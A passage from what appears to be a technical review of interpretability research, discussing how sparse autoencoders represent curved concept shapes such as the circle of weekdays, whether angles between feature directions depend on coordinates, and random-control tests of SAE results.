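If the model's training produces these shapes, an SAE can inherit them. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, such as the days of the year and the number of days separating them. They assume that each value has its own direction and that nearby values have nearby directions. Under these assumptions, the directions trace a shape connected in the same way as the values, so a cycle becomes a loop and a timeline becomes a curve without a loop.

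They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of the two directions is some smooth function g(d²) that decreases from 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Small steps along the curve are therefore proportional to small steps in the concept. These steps add up, so the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path in the concept. Straight-line distances may not be proportional, because the curve can bend. For two features far apart on such a curve, cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how far apart their concepts are.

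A curve may bend because later layers read activations through linear maps. If a model stores a number z only as a position along a line, a linear map can recover z but not z². If it stores z and z² in separate dimensions, a linear map can recover either, and the stored points lie on a curve. Modell and colleagues found this kind of bending in the circles from Engels and colleagues, which rise and fall in a third dimension that the original two-dimensional plots did not show. For the years in GPT-2, the order of points along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99, although these points had passed through an SAE.

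*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why these shapes should arise. The explanation starts from how often two words appear near each other, relative to chance. For the names of months, this depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, so it is about the same for January and March as for June and August.

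Simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns, or eigenvectors, of the table of these numbers. Let C(i − j) be the entry for months i and j. Because C is the same for a gap in either direction and wraps around the year,

Σ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

where the sum runs over the twelve months j and λ is a constant. So the cosine is an eigenvector, and the sine is another with the same λ. Each month's coordinates on this pair are proportional to (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)), which puts the months on a circle.

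Faster waves, which go round two or more times a year, give further pairs of coordinates. When the relation between months decays exponentially with distance, the nth pair has an amplitude of about

√[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

where σ measures how slowly it decays. The second pair is always at least half as large as the first, which would explain why the circles bend out of their plane. For sequences that do not wrap around, such as years, the same argument gives a rippled curve.

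The predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. The proof covers only the word vectors, so the match with language models is an empirical finding.

The months also stayed on a circle in word vectors of moderate size even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. If "snow" appears more often near "January" and "beach" near "July", for example, those words help determine where the months sit on the circle. On this account, the shape starts in the text, but the model learns it during training, so an SAE that reproduces it gets it from the model.

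### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the space between the days on the circle has meaning in Mistral, which the circle alone would not show. "Very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring*, a preprint by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), disputes that reading. It found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early, changed it by one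 to two hours.

They then moved activations around the circle in layer 2 and watched the effect in later layers. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they moved activations in layer 28, close to the output, the behaviour changed much more smoothly. This may explain why other researchers had seen smooth behaviour and taken it as evidence of a continuous ring.

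Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the circular order is spurious. They acknowledge that the model's scores for the names of the days account for much of the step pattern, and that colour or temperature might behave differently because days are an unusually discrete concept. Their finding still changes what a good SAE result would look like. If the model has seven states arranged in a circle, seven separate features could describe the states correctly, and a list of those features would omit only their order.

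### Activations as sums of shapes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a preprint from researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, extends the sparse-sum claim to curved shapes. An activation becomes

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

where each m is a point on a different manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional shape, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For "a cold Monday", one term might be a point on a temperature curve and another a point on the circle of days. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the original claim. The researchers use the model to make their question precise and do not claim that real networks follow it.

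For each manifold, they distinguish the number of values needed to specify a point from the number of dimensions the shape occupies. A circle needs one value, the angle, but occupies two dimensions. A sphere's surface needs two and occupies three. An SAE can represent such a shape in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features, no more than the dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs every point. The features act as coordinates.
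- In shattering, each feature covers its own small region, and the features are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many features have overlapping regions, and several are active at each point.

Capture is the simplest result, and the paper proves that it can occur under certain conditions. The shape must lie in a k-dimensional subspace that some k decoder directions span exactly. If the dictionary's coherence μ is also below 1/(2k − 1), and the SAE reconstructs every point of the shape with an error of at most λ, then an idealised decoder can reconstruct the whole shape from those k features with an error proportional to λ.

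The coherence condition is a rearrangement of the one in the uniqueness theorem, so a single pair of similar directions can make this guarantee inapplicable too. This theorem also assumes that the right k directions exist, without showing that training would find them. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with a form of matching pursuit that, unlike most SAEs, can give features negative weights. With only positive weights, two directions can represent only points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions.

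SAEs that treat concepts as points, such as SpaDE, have a different problem. They reconstruct an activation as an average of nearby points, so each point has to represent a combination of all the concepts present. With seven days and ten temperatures, such an SAE might need 70 points, one for each combination, while 17 features could be enough if they add together. The paper proves that these points generally lie away from the shapes of the individual concepts, so they cannot show what each shape looks like by itself.

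### A circle covered by seven features

Dilution is easiest to see with the seven days on a circle of radius 1. Suppose that the SAE has one feature pointing at each day, with the code

z_j = 1.53 × ReLU(cos(φ − θ_j) − 0.5)

where φ is the angle of the activation and θ_j is the angle of feature j. Each feature is active within 60 degrees of its own day. The days are about 51 degrees apart, so each feature is also weakly active on the two neighbouring days:

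| Input | Tuesday feature alone | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.19 | Sunday 0.19, Monday 0.76, Tuesday 0.19 |
| Tuesday | 0.76 | Monday 0.19, Tuesday 0.76, Wednesday 0.19 |
| Wednesday | 0.19 | Tuesday 0.19, Wednesday 0.76, Thursday 0.19 |
| Thursday | 0 | Wednesday 0.19, Thursday 0.76, Friday 0.19 |

The Tuesday feature alone cannot distinguish the other six days from one another. A researcher would reasonably label it "Tuesday" and have no reason to suspect that the model arranges the days in a circle.

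The group contains much more information. The feature with the largest value identifies the day. The overlaps give the order of the days, because the Monday feature is active on some of the same inputs as the Sunday and Tuesday features, and so on around the week in a loop. The decoder directions give the activation's position. For Monday, the sideways parts of the Sunday and Tuesday directions cancel, leaving 0.76 + 2 × 0.19 × 0.62, or about 1, along Monday's direction, which matches the original activation.

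This is dilution because seven features cover a shape that occupies two dimensions, and three of them are active on each day. If each feature covered a narrower range, only one would be active on each day, and the SAE would have shattered the circle. The decoder directions would still show the order of the days, but the overlaps would not.

The example also shows why changing one feature can have odd effects. Adding the Tuesday direction at full strength to Monday's activation produces, instead of Tuesday, a point halfway between the two days in angle and at 1.8 times the circle's radius. The model may never have had an activation there.

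### Tests on synthetic shapes and on Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* first used synthetic data with known shapes to test which of these outcomes training produces. The data contained 48 manifolds, six variants of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. The manifolds were placed at random in 128 dimensions and scaled to the same average size so that no shape would dominate the loss. Each data point was the sum of points on four manifolds. TopK SAEs with 512 features were then trained on this data, with between 3 and 25 features allowed to be active at once.

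The SAE captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, it split shapes among unrelated groups of features, and with more, it diluted them. But the shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so fully capturing four of them takes about ten features. With only about four active, the SAE therefore cannot have fully captured every shape in each data point.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect. The dimensions that its 48 shapes occupy add up to 126, just under the 128 available. The shapes overlap somewhat because they are placed randomly, but language models are thought to represent far more structure than they have dimensions for.

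The experiment on a real model used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, without an SAE. The inputs were filled-in templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, years on a helix, and temperatures and ages on curves. This matters for the question of inheritance because it shows that the shapes were there before any SAE was involved.

They then trained five SAE designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each shape, they selected features one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variation, and measured how well the selection reconstructed the shape. On average, reconstruction levelled off only with far more features than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, and they concluded that the SAEs dilute these shapes across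 many features.

The selection method may overstate how many features a shape needs. After it picks a direction, it removes all variation along that line, so picking the opposite direction next would gain nothing, although an SAE whose feature activations can't be negative needs both. But the individual features also suggest dilution. Along the curve for years, each was active over a limited range that overlapped with others. Some tracked the decade, while others tracked the final digit, switching on once every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an informal account of the same work, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat that is active at the other end.

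The paper argues that accurate reconstruction necessarily preserves the model's geometry, so the only problem is how the SAE organises it. That is too strong for SAEs with an explained variance of about 0.85, which can still miss a shape that accounts for little of the variance, so each shape needs to be checked separately. For days and colours, the researchers took three features per shape and compared several ways of recovering it. Projecting the model's activations onto the space spanned by the three decoder directions worked better than using the SAE's codes. The three directions therefore spanned roughly the right subspace, even though the codes represented the shape within it less accurately.

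### Finding the groups

The researchers knew which shape they were looking for in these tests. To find unknown shapes, they need a way to tell which of 32,768 features belong together. They compared five measures of similarity between features. Cosine similarity between decoder directions was one of the measures that failed, although Engels and colleagues had used it successfully.

The measure they favour comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

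p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i reflects how often feature i is active overall, and the coupling J_ij reflects how much features i and j affect each other's chances once all the other features are known. If feature j switches on and nothing else changes, the log-odds that feature i is active rise by 4J_ij.

This has two advantages over counting how often features are active together. First, h_i accounts for features that coincide with everything because they are active on nearly every token. Second, if two features coincide only because both follow a third, their own coupling can be close to zero. Features that capture a shape together have positive couplings, features that shatter it have negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The researchers therefore group features by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign.

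The test of the five measures used three features each for colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high similarity within each set of three and low similarity between sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when another is) separated the sets most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths did not.

The circle of seven features shows that cosine similarity can fail to identify features that belong to one shape. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but days two apart have −0.22 and days three apart have −0.90. The average over all 21 pairs is −0.17, lower than the 0 for unrelated features at right angles. If the three chosen features were Monday, Wednesday and Friday, every pair would have a negative cosine similarity.

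The same numbers are compatible with the earlier success of Engels and colleagues, whose method needed only a chain of similar features. With a threshold of 0.5, Monday links to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on, so all seven days end up in one cluster. Their circles were also closer to cones, which suggests that the day features share a component for "some day of the week". If that component is as large as the circle's radius, the cosines rise to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05 for days one, two and three apart, which makes clustering easier. Engels and colleagues were also looking through many clusters for a few clear shapes, so they did not need cosine similarity to group every shape correctly.

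The new test is too small to settle which measure is best. Nine features give only nine pairs within a shape and 27 between shapes, and the researchers chose the features using labels for the concepts. Colours, days and temperature are also different topics, so a measure that only grouped features by topic could pass, even if it could not distinguish a curve from a collection of related words. A fairer test would include several shapes that occur in the same kind of text, such as days, months and times of day.

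The researchers also ran the whole method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They say that grouping features after training is possible but unreliable, because features that respond to several things make the pattern of co-activation less clear. Goodfire says it is developing new designs to find manifolds directly.

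## Whether angles between directions are facts about the model

All three views rely on angles. Defenders of inheritance compare decoder directions by angle, critics measure how far absorption and hedging tilt those directions, and Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity to sort features into groups. But an angle depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations as well as on the model, and the same computation can have different angles in different coordinates.

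### The same computation at 90 and 45 degrees

Suppose a model has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation x = (2, 3) that contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. A linear map A that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the angle between the feature directions from 90 degrees to 45 degrees. The activation becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

A probe with weights (1, 0) used to read the first feature correctly as 2. On the new activation those weights give 5, but the weights (1, −1) give 5 − 3 = 2, and they recover the right value for every other activation too. An SAE can adjust in the same way:

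| | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Encoder vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1), 90 degrees apart | (1, −1) and (0, 1), 135 degrees apart |
| Code | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1), 90 degrees apart | (1, 0) and (1, 1), 45 degrees apart |

The code is the same and the reconstruction is exact in both columns. If the next layer's weights change in the same way as the probe's did, the model's output is also the same.

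In the Detroit example, absorption produced the same two angles, 45 degrees between the decoder vectors and 135 degrees between the encoder vectors. The angles alone therefore cannot show whether an SAE distorted two perpendicular features or the features were never perpendicular in these coordinates.

### The causal inner product

A language model's output layer has exactly this freedom. As in the account of Jiang and colleagues' theory, let f(x) be the vector for the context and g(y) the vector for a possible next token. The probabilities depend only on the dot products f(x) · g(y). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can make the replacements

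g(y) → A g(y) + β and f(x) → (A⁻¹)ᵀ f(x)

for any invertible A and any fixed vector β without changing a single probability. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one A over another, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary angles between token vectors to mean anything.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing an inner product that fits the meanings of the concepts. It calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles.

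To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors in the vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors first, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles.

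Suppose the token vectors in the small example had variance 1 along each axis and no correlation before the map. Afterwards, their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The formula then gives (1, 0) and (1, 1) an inner product of 1 − 1 = 0, which restores the right angle. Unlike ordinary angles, this inner product is the same in whatever coordinates training produces.

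Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal still leaves one free number per dimension in the formula. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. This choice affects every angle between concepts that are not separable. For example, suppose two separable concepts lie along the axes. Any inner product a u₁v₁ + b u₂v₂ with positive a and b keeps them perpendicular, but the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45 degrees if a and b are equal and 63 degrees if b is four times a. The theory therefore supports claims that two concepts are perpendicular much better than claims that they are 45 degrees apart.

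Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, such as singular to plural, male to female and French to German. They defined each concept's direction as the average difference over a list of word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, a pair left out of the average lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the step from a thing to one of its parts. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

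In LLaMA-2, ordinary angles gave roughly the same results as the causal inner product, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that how training starts, or some implicit pressure during it, may favour token vectors that vary about equally in all directions. In Gemma 2B, ordinary angles did not reflect the concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did. Whether ordinary angles are informative at the output therefore depends on the model.

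They also steered the model by adding Cov(g)⁻¹ times the male-to-female direction to f(x). This raised the odds of "queen" against "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The result shows how the right angle affects the model's word probabilities, but it is not a separate test of the angle, because the formula for the probabilities already implies it. Under that formula, the log-odds of "King" against "king" change by the size of the step times the causal inner product of g(King) − g(king) with the gender direction.

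### Hierarchies as right angles

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite, so no list of word pairs defines them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these concepts by requiring that moving along the "animal" direction make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammal words relative to bird words. If it changed those odds, the direction would be a blend of "animal" and something narrower.

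It follows that every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. Words for other things must have a dot product of 0. Fixing these values gives the vector a length as well as a direction, and the paper then proves, among other relations, that

- "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal" − "animal", and
- "animal" is perpendicular to "bird" − "mammal".

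The vector for "mammal" itself is not perpendicular to the vector for "animal". In the Detroit example, this convention makes p + c the vector for "Detroit" and c the difference between "Detroit" and "US city".

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with WordNet, a database that groups English words by kind. In Gemma, after whitening the token vectors, they estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. The theory predicts that a word scores exactly 1 on its own category's vector. Words they had not used in the estimate scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which vector belonged to which word.

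### What random vectors give

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles would appear whatever the model had learned. Whitening pushes the token vectors apart. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, and any hierarchy would pass the test, including an invented one.

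Their example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that d, e and f are "rubes", and that a is the kind of blegg called a "lant". With perpendicular token vectors of length 1, the vector for "blegg" under Park and colleagues' scaling is the average (a + b + c)/3. (The post uses the sum, for which the first relation below would fail.) The vector for "lant" is just a. Then

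blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and "blegg" is also perpendicular to a − b. The invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem perfectly, though it has nothing to do with language.

Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the space has dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair of token vectors exactly perpendicular. Gemma 2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. But the cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma 2B, so two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

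Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on categories made of random objects and found similar right angles. They found them again when they used real animal categories with an untrained, random set of token vectors. Words for joy were also perpendicular to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This last result is weaker evidence against the original finding than the other two, because words with opposite meanings often occur in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors could reasonably be unrelated or even similar.

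Lee and colleagues add that one natural control, replacing "animal" with a random vector r, proves little. The control computes the cosine between "mammal" − r and r. If "mammal" and r are perpendicular and equally long, the result is −0.71, far from the 0 found for the real hierarchy, but only because subtracting r from any unrelated vector leaves a vector that points partly away from r.

So nearly perpendicular directions are not, by themselves, evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy or that two concepts are separable. The evidence for three other findings is stronger.

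The first is the result on unused words. Animal words that were not used to estimate the "animal" vector still scored high on it. We would not expect this from random token vectors, and it did not happen with the shuffled ones. This shows that words of one kind share a component in the trained model, whether or not any directions are at right angles.

The second is the pattern of angles that are not close to 90 degrees. In LLaMA-2, the verb concepts tended to overlap with one another, as did language pairs that shared a language. For example, English to French overlapped with French to German but was nearly perpendicular to German to Spanish. Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic. The step from "adding" to "adds" is the step from "add" to "adds" minus the step from "add" to "adding", so it must share a component with both. But the step from lower to upper case also overlapped with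 every language pair except French to Spanish, which would not happen with random vectors. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalizes all nouns, English capitalizes only proper nouns, and French and Spanish follow similar conventions.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses counts of which words appear near each other to predict that the leading principal components will separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The prediction held for simple word vectors and extended well to language models. It resembles Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months. The result suggests that a model can learn a hierarchy from text without placing its levels exactly at right angles.

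None of this carries over directly to SAEs. Park and colleagues whiten using the covariance of the output vocabulary's vectors, and their argument holds only for vectors whose inner products enter the final softmax, so whitening the middle layers with the same covariance would have no theoretical basis. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also requires each concept to correspond to a single token, which rules out "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", and studies intermediate layers by other means.

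### Which changes count as redescription

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a general rule for this problem in the preprint *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Anyone who makes a claim about representations should say which changes of coordinates they count as describing the same thing, and then use only measurements that those changes don't affect. The "group" in the title is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, and its "action" is what those changes do to an object. The paper considers three such sets, each with an optional shift: all invertible linear maps, rotations and reflections with uniform rescaling, and rotations and reflections alone.

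A steering vector and a probe behave differently under these changes. A steering vector v is a step between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w must keep giving the same scores, so it becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. In the small example, both were (1, 0) for the first feature. After the map, the steering vector is still (1, 0) but the probe is (1, −1), so they are 45 degrees apart. Researchers often compare the two by cosine similarity because computers store both as lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues accept such a comparison only if the researcher has fixed a way of measuring angles.

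SAEs contain both kinds of object. A decoder direction is a step that the SAE adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder vector is a probe. This is why the map in the example brought the decoder vectors closer together and moved the encoder vectors further apart.

Properties that don't involve angles are more robust. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models with the same output probabilities. Inclusion of one concept in another can also be defined without angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats a concept such as "bird" as the region where the scores for several attributes, such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs", all exceed their thresholds. If the probes change along with the activations, every word stays on the same side of every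 threshold.

The model's architecture allows some changes of coordinates regardless of what researchers choose. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, compares a query vector with key vectors by dot product to get a score for each key. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score the same. This can change the angle between two keys, so that angle isn't a fact about what the model computes. Many recent models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates, which allows fewer of these changes, but the remaining ones can still stretch some pairs more than others and so alter angles.

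The change to queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, where researchers usually train SAEs, so it does not rule out claims about angles there. Ordinary length also matters to some extent in the residual stream, because most recent transformers use it to rescale the input to each layer. A rotation preserves that length, but the map in the small example would not, so it would change the layers' outputs in ways that new weights could not generally undo.

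One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and its angles are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues agree, but if other weights could compute the same function with different angles, then the angles are facts only about that set of weights and the training run that produced it. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the same angles recur across training runs.

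### Rescaling activations before training an SAE

An SAE can keep the same code under any invertible map of the activations, but training on the mapped activations need not find an equivalent dictionary, because the loss changes. Yao and colleagues show that when the map takes x to Ax + b, the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ becomes Ae, and that its squared length stays the same for every possible error only if A is a rotation or reflection.

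In the small example, an error of 0.2 in the second feature is (0, 0.2) before the map, which gives a squared error of 0.04. After the map, it is (0.2, 0.2) and the squared error is 0.08, while an error of 0.2 in the first feature still gives 0.04. Training in the new coordinates would therefore put more weight on reconstructing the second feature accurately.

The sparsity rule changes as well if the SAE fixes decoder directions at length 1. The direction (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the SAE has to shorten it and multiply that feature's activation by 1.41 to compensate. For the code (2, 3), this raises the L1 penalty from 5λ to 6.24λ. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could also keep a different feature. If the original scores are 3 and 2.5, it keeps the first feature, but rescaling raises the second score to 3.54, so it keeps the second instead.

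Multiplying every activation by the same number s is a milder change because it preserves all angles. It multiplies the squared error by s² and the L1 penalty by s, so doubling the activations has the same effect as halving λ. A TopK SAE has no λ and would be unaffected.

Whitening the activations is a much larger change. Suppose that 99% of their variance lies along one direction and 1% along another. An SAE that ignored the second direction would have an explained variance of 0.99 on the original activations but only 0.5 on the whitened ones. Whitening would lead an SAE to use features for directions in which the original activations barely vary. It would probably also reduce the unevenness that Li and colleagues and Fel and colleagues found in the spread of decoder directions, if that unevenness follows the variance of the activations.

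The choice of coordinates matters least when activations are sparse enough for perfect reconstruction. In the earlier example, two lines are 53 degrees apart and one feature is active at a time. The map A reduces the angle between the lines to about 30 degrees. An SAE that reconstructs the new activations exactly must still find both lines, and undoing the map recovers their original directions. Only the angle, not the existence of the two lines, depends on the coordinates here.

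Real SAEs have reconstruction error, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. One could test the question directly by training one SAE on ordinary activations and another on whitened ones, mapping the second dictionary back, and counting the matching features. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed would provide a baseline. Yao and colleagues' analysis is theoretical and includes no such experiment.

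### What a claim about angles has to specify

Yao and colleagues list the changes that common measurements survive. Applied to SAEs, with a few additions that follow from the same reasoning, the list looks like this:

| Measurement | Linear changes it survives |
|---|---|
| Which features are active together, if the SAE changes to match | Any invertible map |
| The plane or larger subspace that a group of features spans | Any invertible map |
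| Whether two steps are exactly parallel | Any invertible map |
| Cosine similarity, and clusters based on it | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| The leading principal components, and explained variance | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| Squared error, and the length of a steering vector | Rotations and reflections |

The plane that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week passes the strictest test, because any invertible linear map preserves it, along with the order of the days around it. The roundness of the circle fails the test, since such a map can turn a circle into an ellipse. Li and colleagues' parallelograms also pass if they are exact. They also measured how quickly the spread of their decoder directions falls off, but that rate does not pass, because for any dictionary that spans the whole space, one can choose coordinates in which the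 directions spread evenly if they are allowed to differ in length.

Changing the coordinates would change the angles between "blue square" and its two components, but all three would still lie in the same plane. This makes composites easier to identify than if we had only the angles to go on. Penalising cosine similarity and choosing an L0 by low average similarity both treat right angles as special, so these methods could favour different dictionaries in different coordinates.

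A large dictionary's angles are still not arbitrary as a whole, because a change of coordinates can alter the angle between any given pair of distinct directions but cannot turn one large arrangement into any other. In 768 dimensions, choosing an inner product means setting about 295,000 numbers, while placing 32,000 directions takes about 24.5 million.

A claim that decoder directions reflect the model's geometry should state the layer, the site within it, and the inner product. If the inner product involves whitening, the claim should also state which vectors were used to compute the covariance. It should report the cosine similarity that unrelated directions would have under the same procedure. It should compare decoder directions with differences between average activations rather than with probe weights, because only the differences transform as decoder directions do when the coordinates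 change. If a decoder direction lies exactly along such a difference, it does so in all coordinates, but a cosine similarity of 0.9 between them depends on the inner product.

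## Whether random controls produce the same results

Even a claim about a dictionary's geometry that specifies the layer and inner product may rest on a result that would have appeared without any learning. Researchers check for this with a random control, in which they replace one supposed source of the result with random numbers and repeat the measurement. If an SAE with random decoder directions scores as well on a test as a trained one, a high score on that test is not evidence that the trained directions came from the model.

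A tie between a trained SAE and a random control shows only that the test doesn't distinguish them. The trained SAE may still have learned something, just as two students who both get full marks on an easy exam may know very different amounts.

Random controls test whether a score depends on what the SAE or the language model learned. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at random values, and Heap and colleagues randomized the language model.

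### When the true features are known

Before testing real activations, Korznikov and colleagues ran the synthetic test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, in two versions. In one, every feature had the same 0.6% chance of being active, and TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

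The other version produced the low recovery rates described earlier, 43% for TopK and 7 to 9% for the rest. In that version, a feature's chance of being active ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16. The SAEs mostly recovered the common features, so they captured more of the activity than these percentages suggest. Korznikov and colleagues spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. But in a study of geometry, each direction counts once, however rarely its feature is active, so a dictionary that lacks most of the true directions is a poor guide even if it reconstructs well.

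The data may also be harder to decode than a language model's activations. Suppose the encoder already has the true directions and every active feature has strength 1. The other active features add noise to each dot product, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then score above 1, but only about 10 of the 20 active ones would. With 160 active features out of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, as in the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation puts about 5 inactive features and 80 active ones above 1. TopK's success in the first version shows that the data was enough to determine the directions, so this difficulty doesn't excuse the three designs that failed.

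*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that is easier in this respect but more realistic in others. It builds activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features form hierarchies in which no two siblings are active together, and others are correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because researchers assume SAEs for real models are also too small to hold every feature.

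No SAE design recovered the features fully. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at detecting when a feature was active, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974, so the SAEs lost some information that a linear method could recover. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it used accidental overlaps between directions.

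Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training rather than in the linear representation hypothesis. This must be right for the benchmark, since they built its data to satisfy the hypothesis. It doesn't follow that the hypothesis holds for language models, where an SAE could fail both because it is flawed or poorly trained and because the hypothesis is false.

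The evidence that SAEs generally fail to recover the true directions is stronger than the evidence about which design does best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this benchmark and measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest decoder direction. TopK averaged 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the L0, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31 or 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, found Matryoshka the best of their five designs. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so some of the failures Korznikov and colleagues report may come from how they trained the SAEs.

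### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2 2B, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout. Training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting vectors, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
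- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

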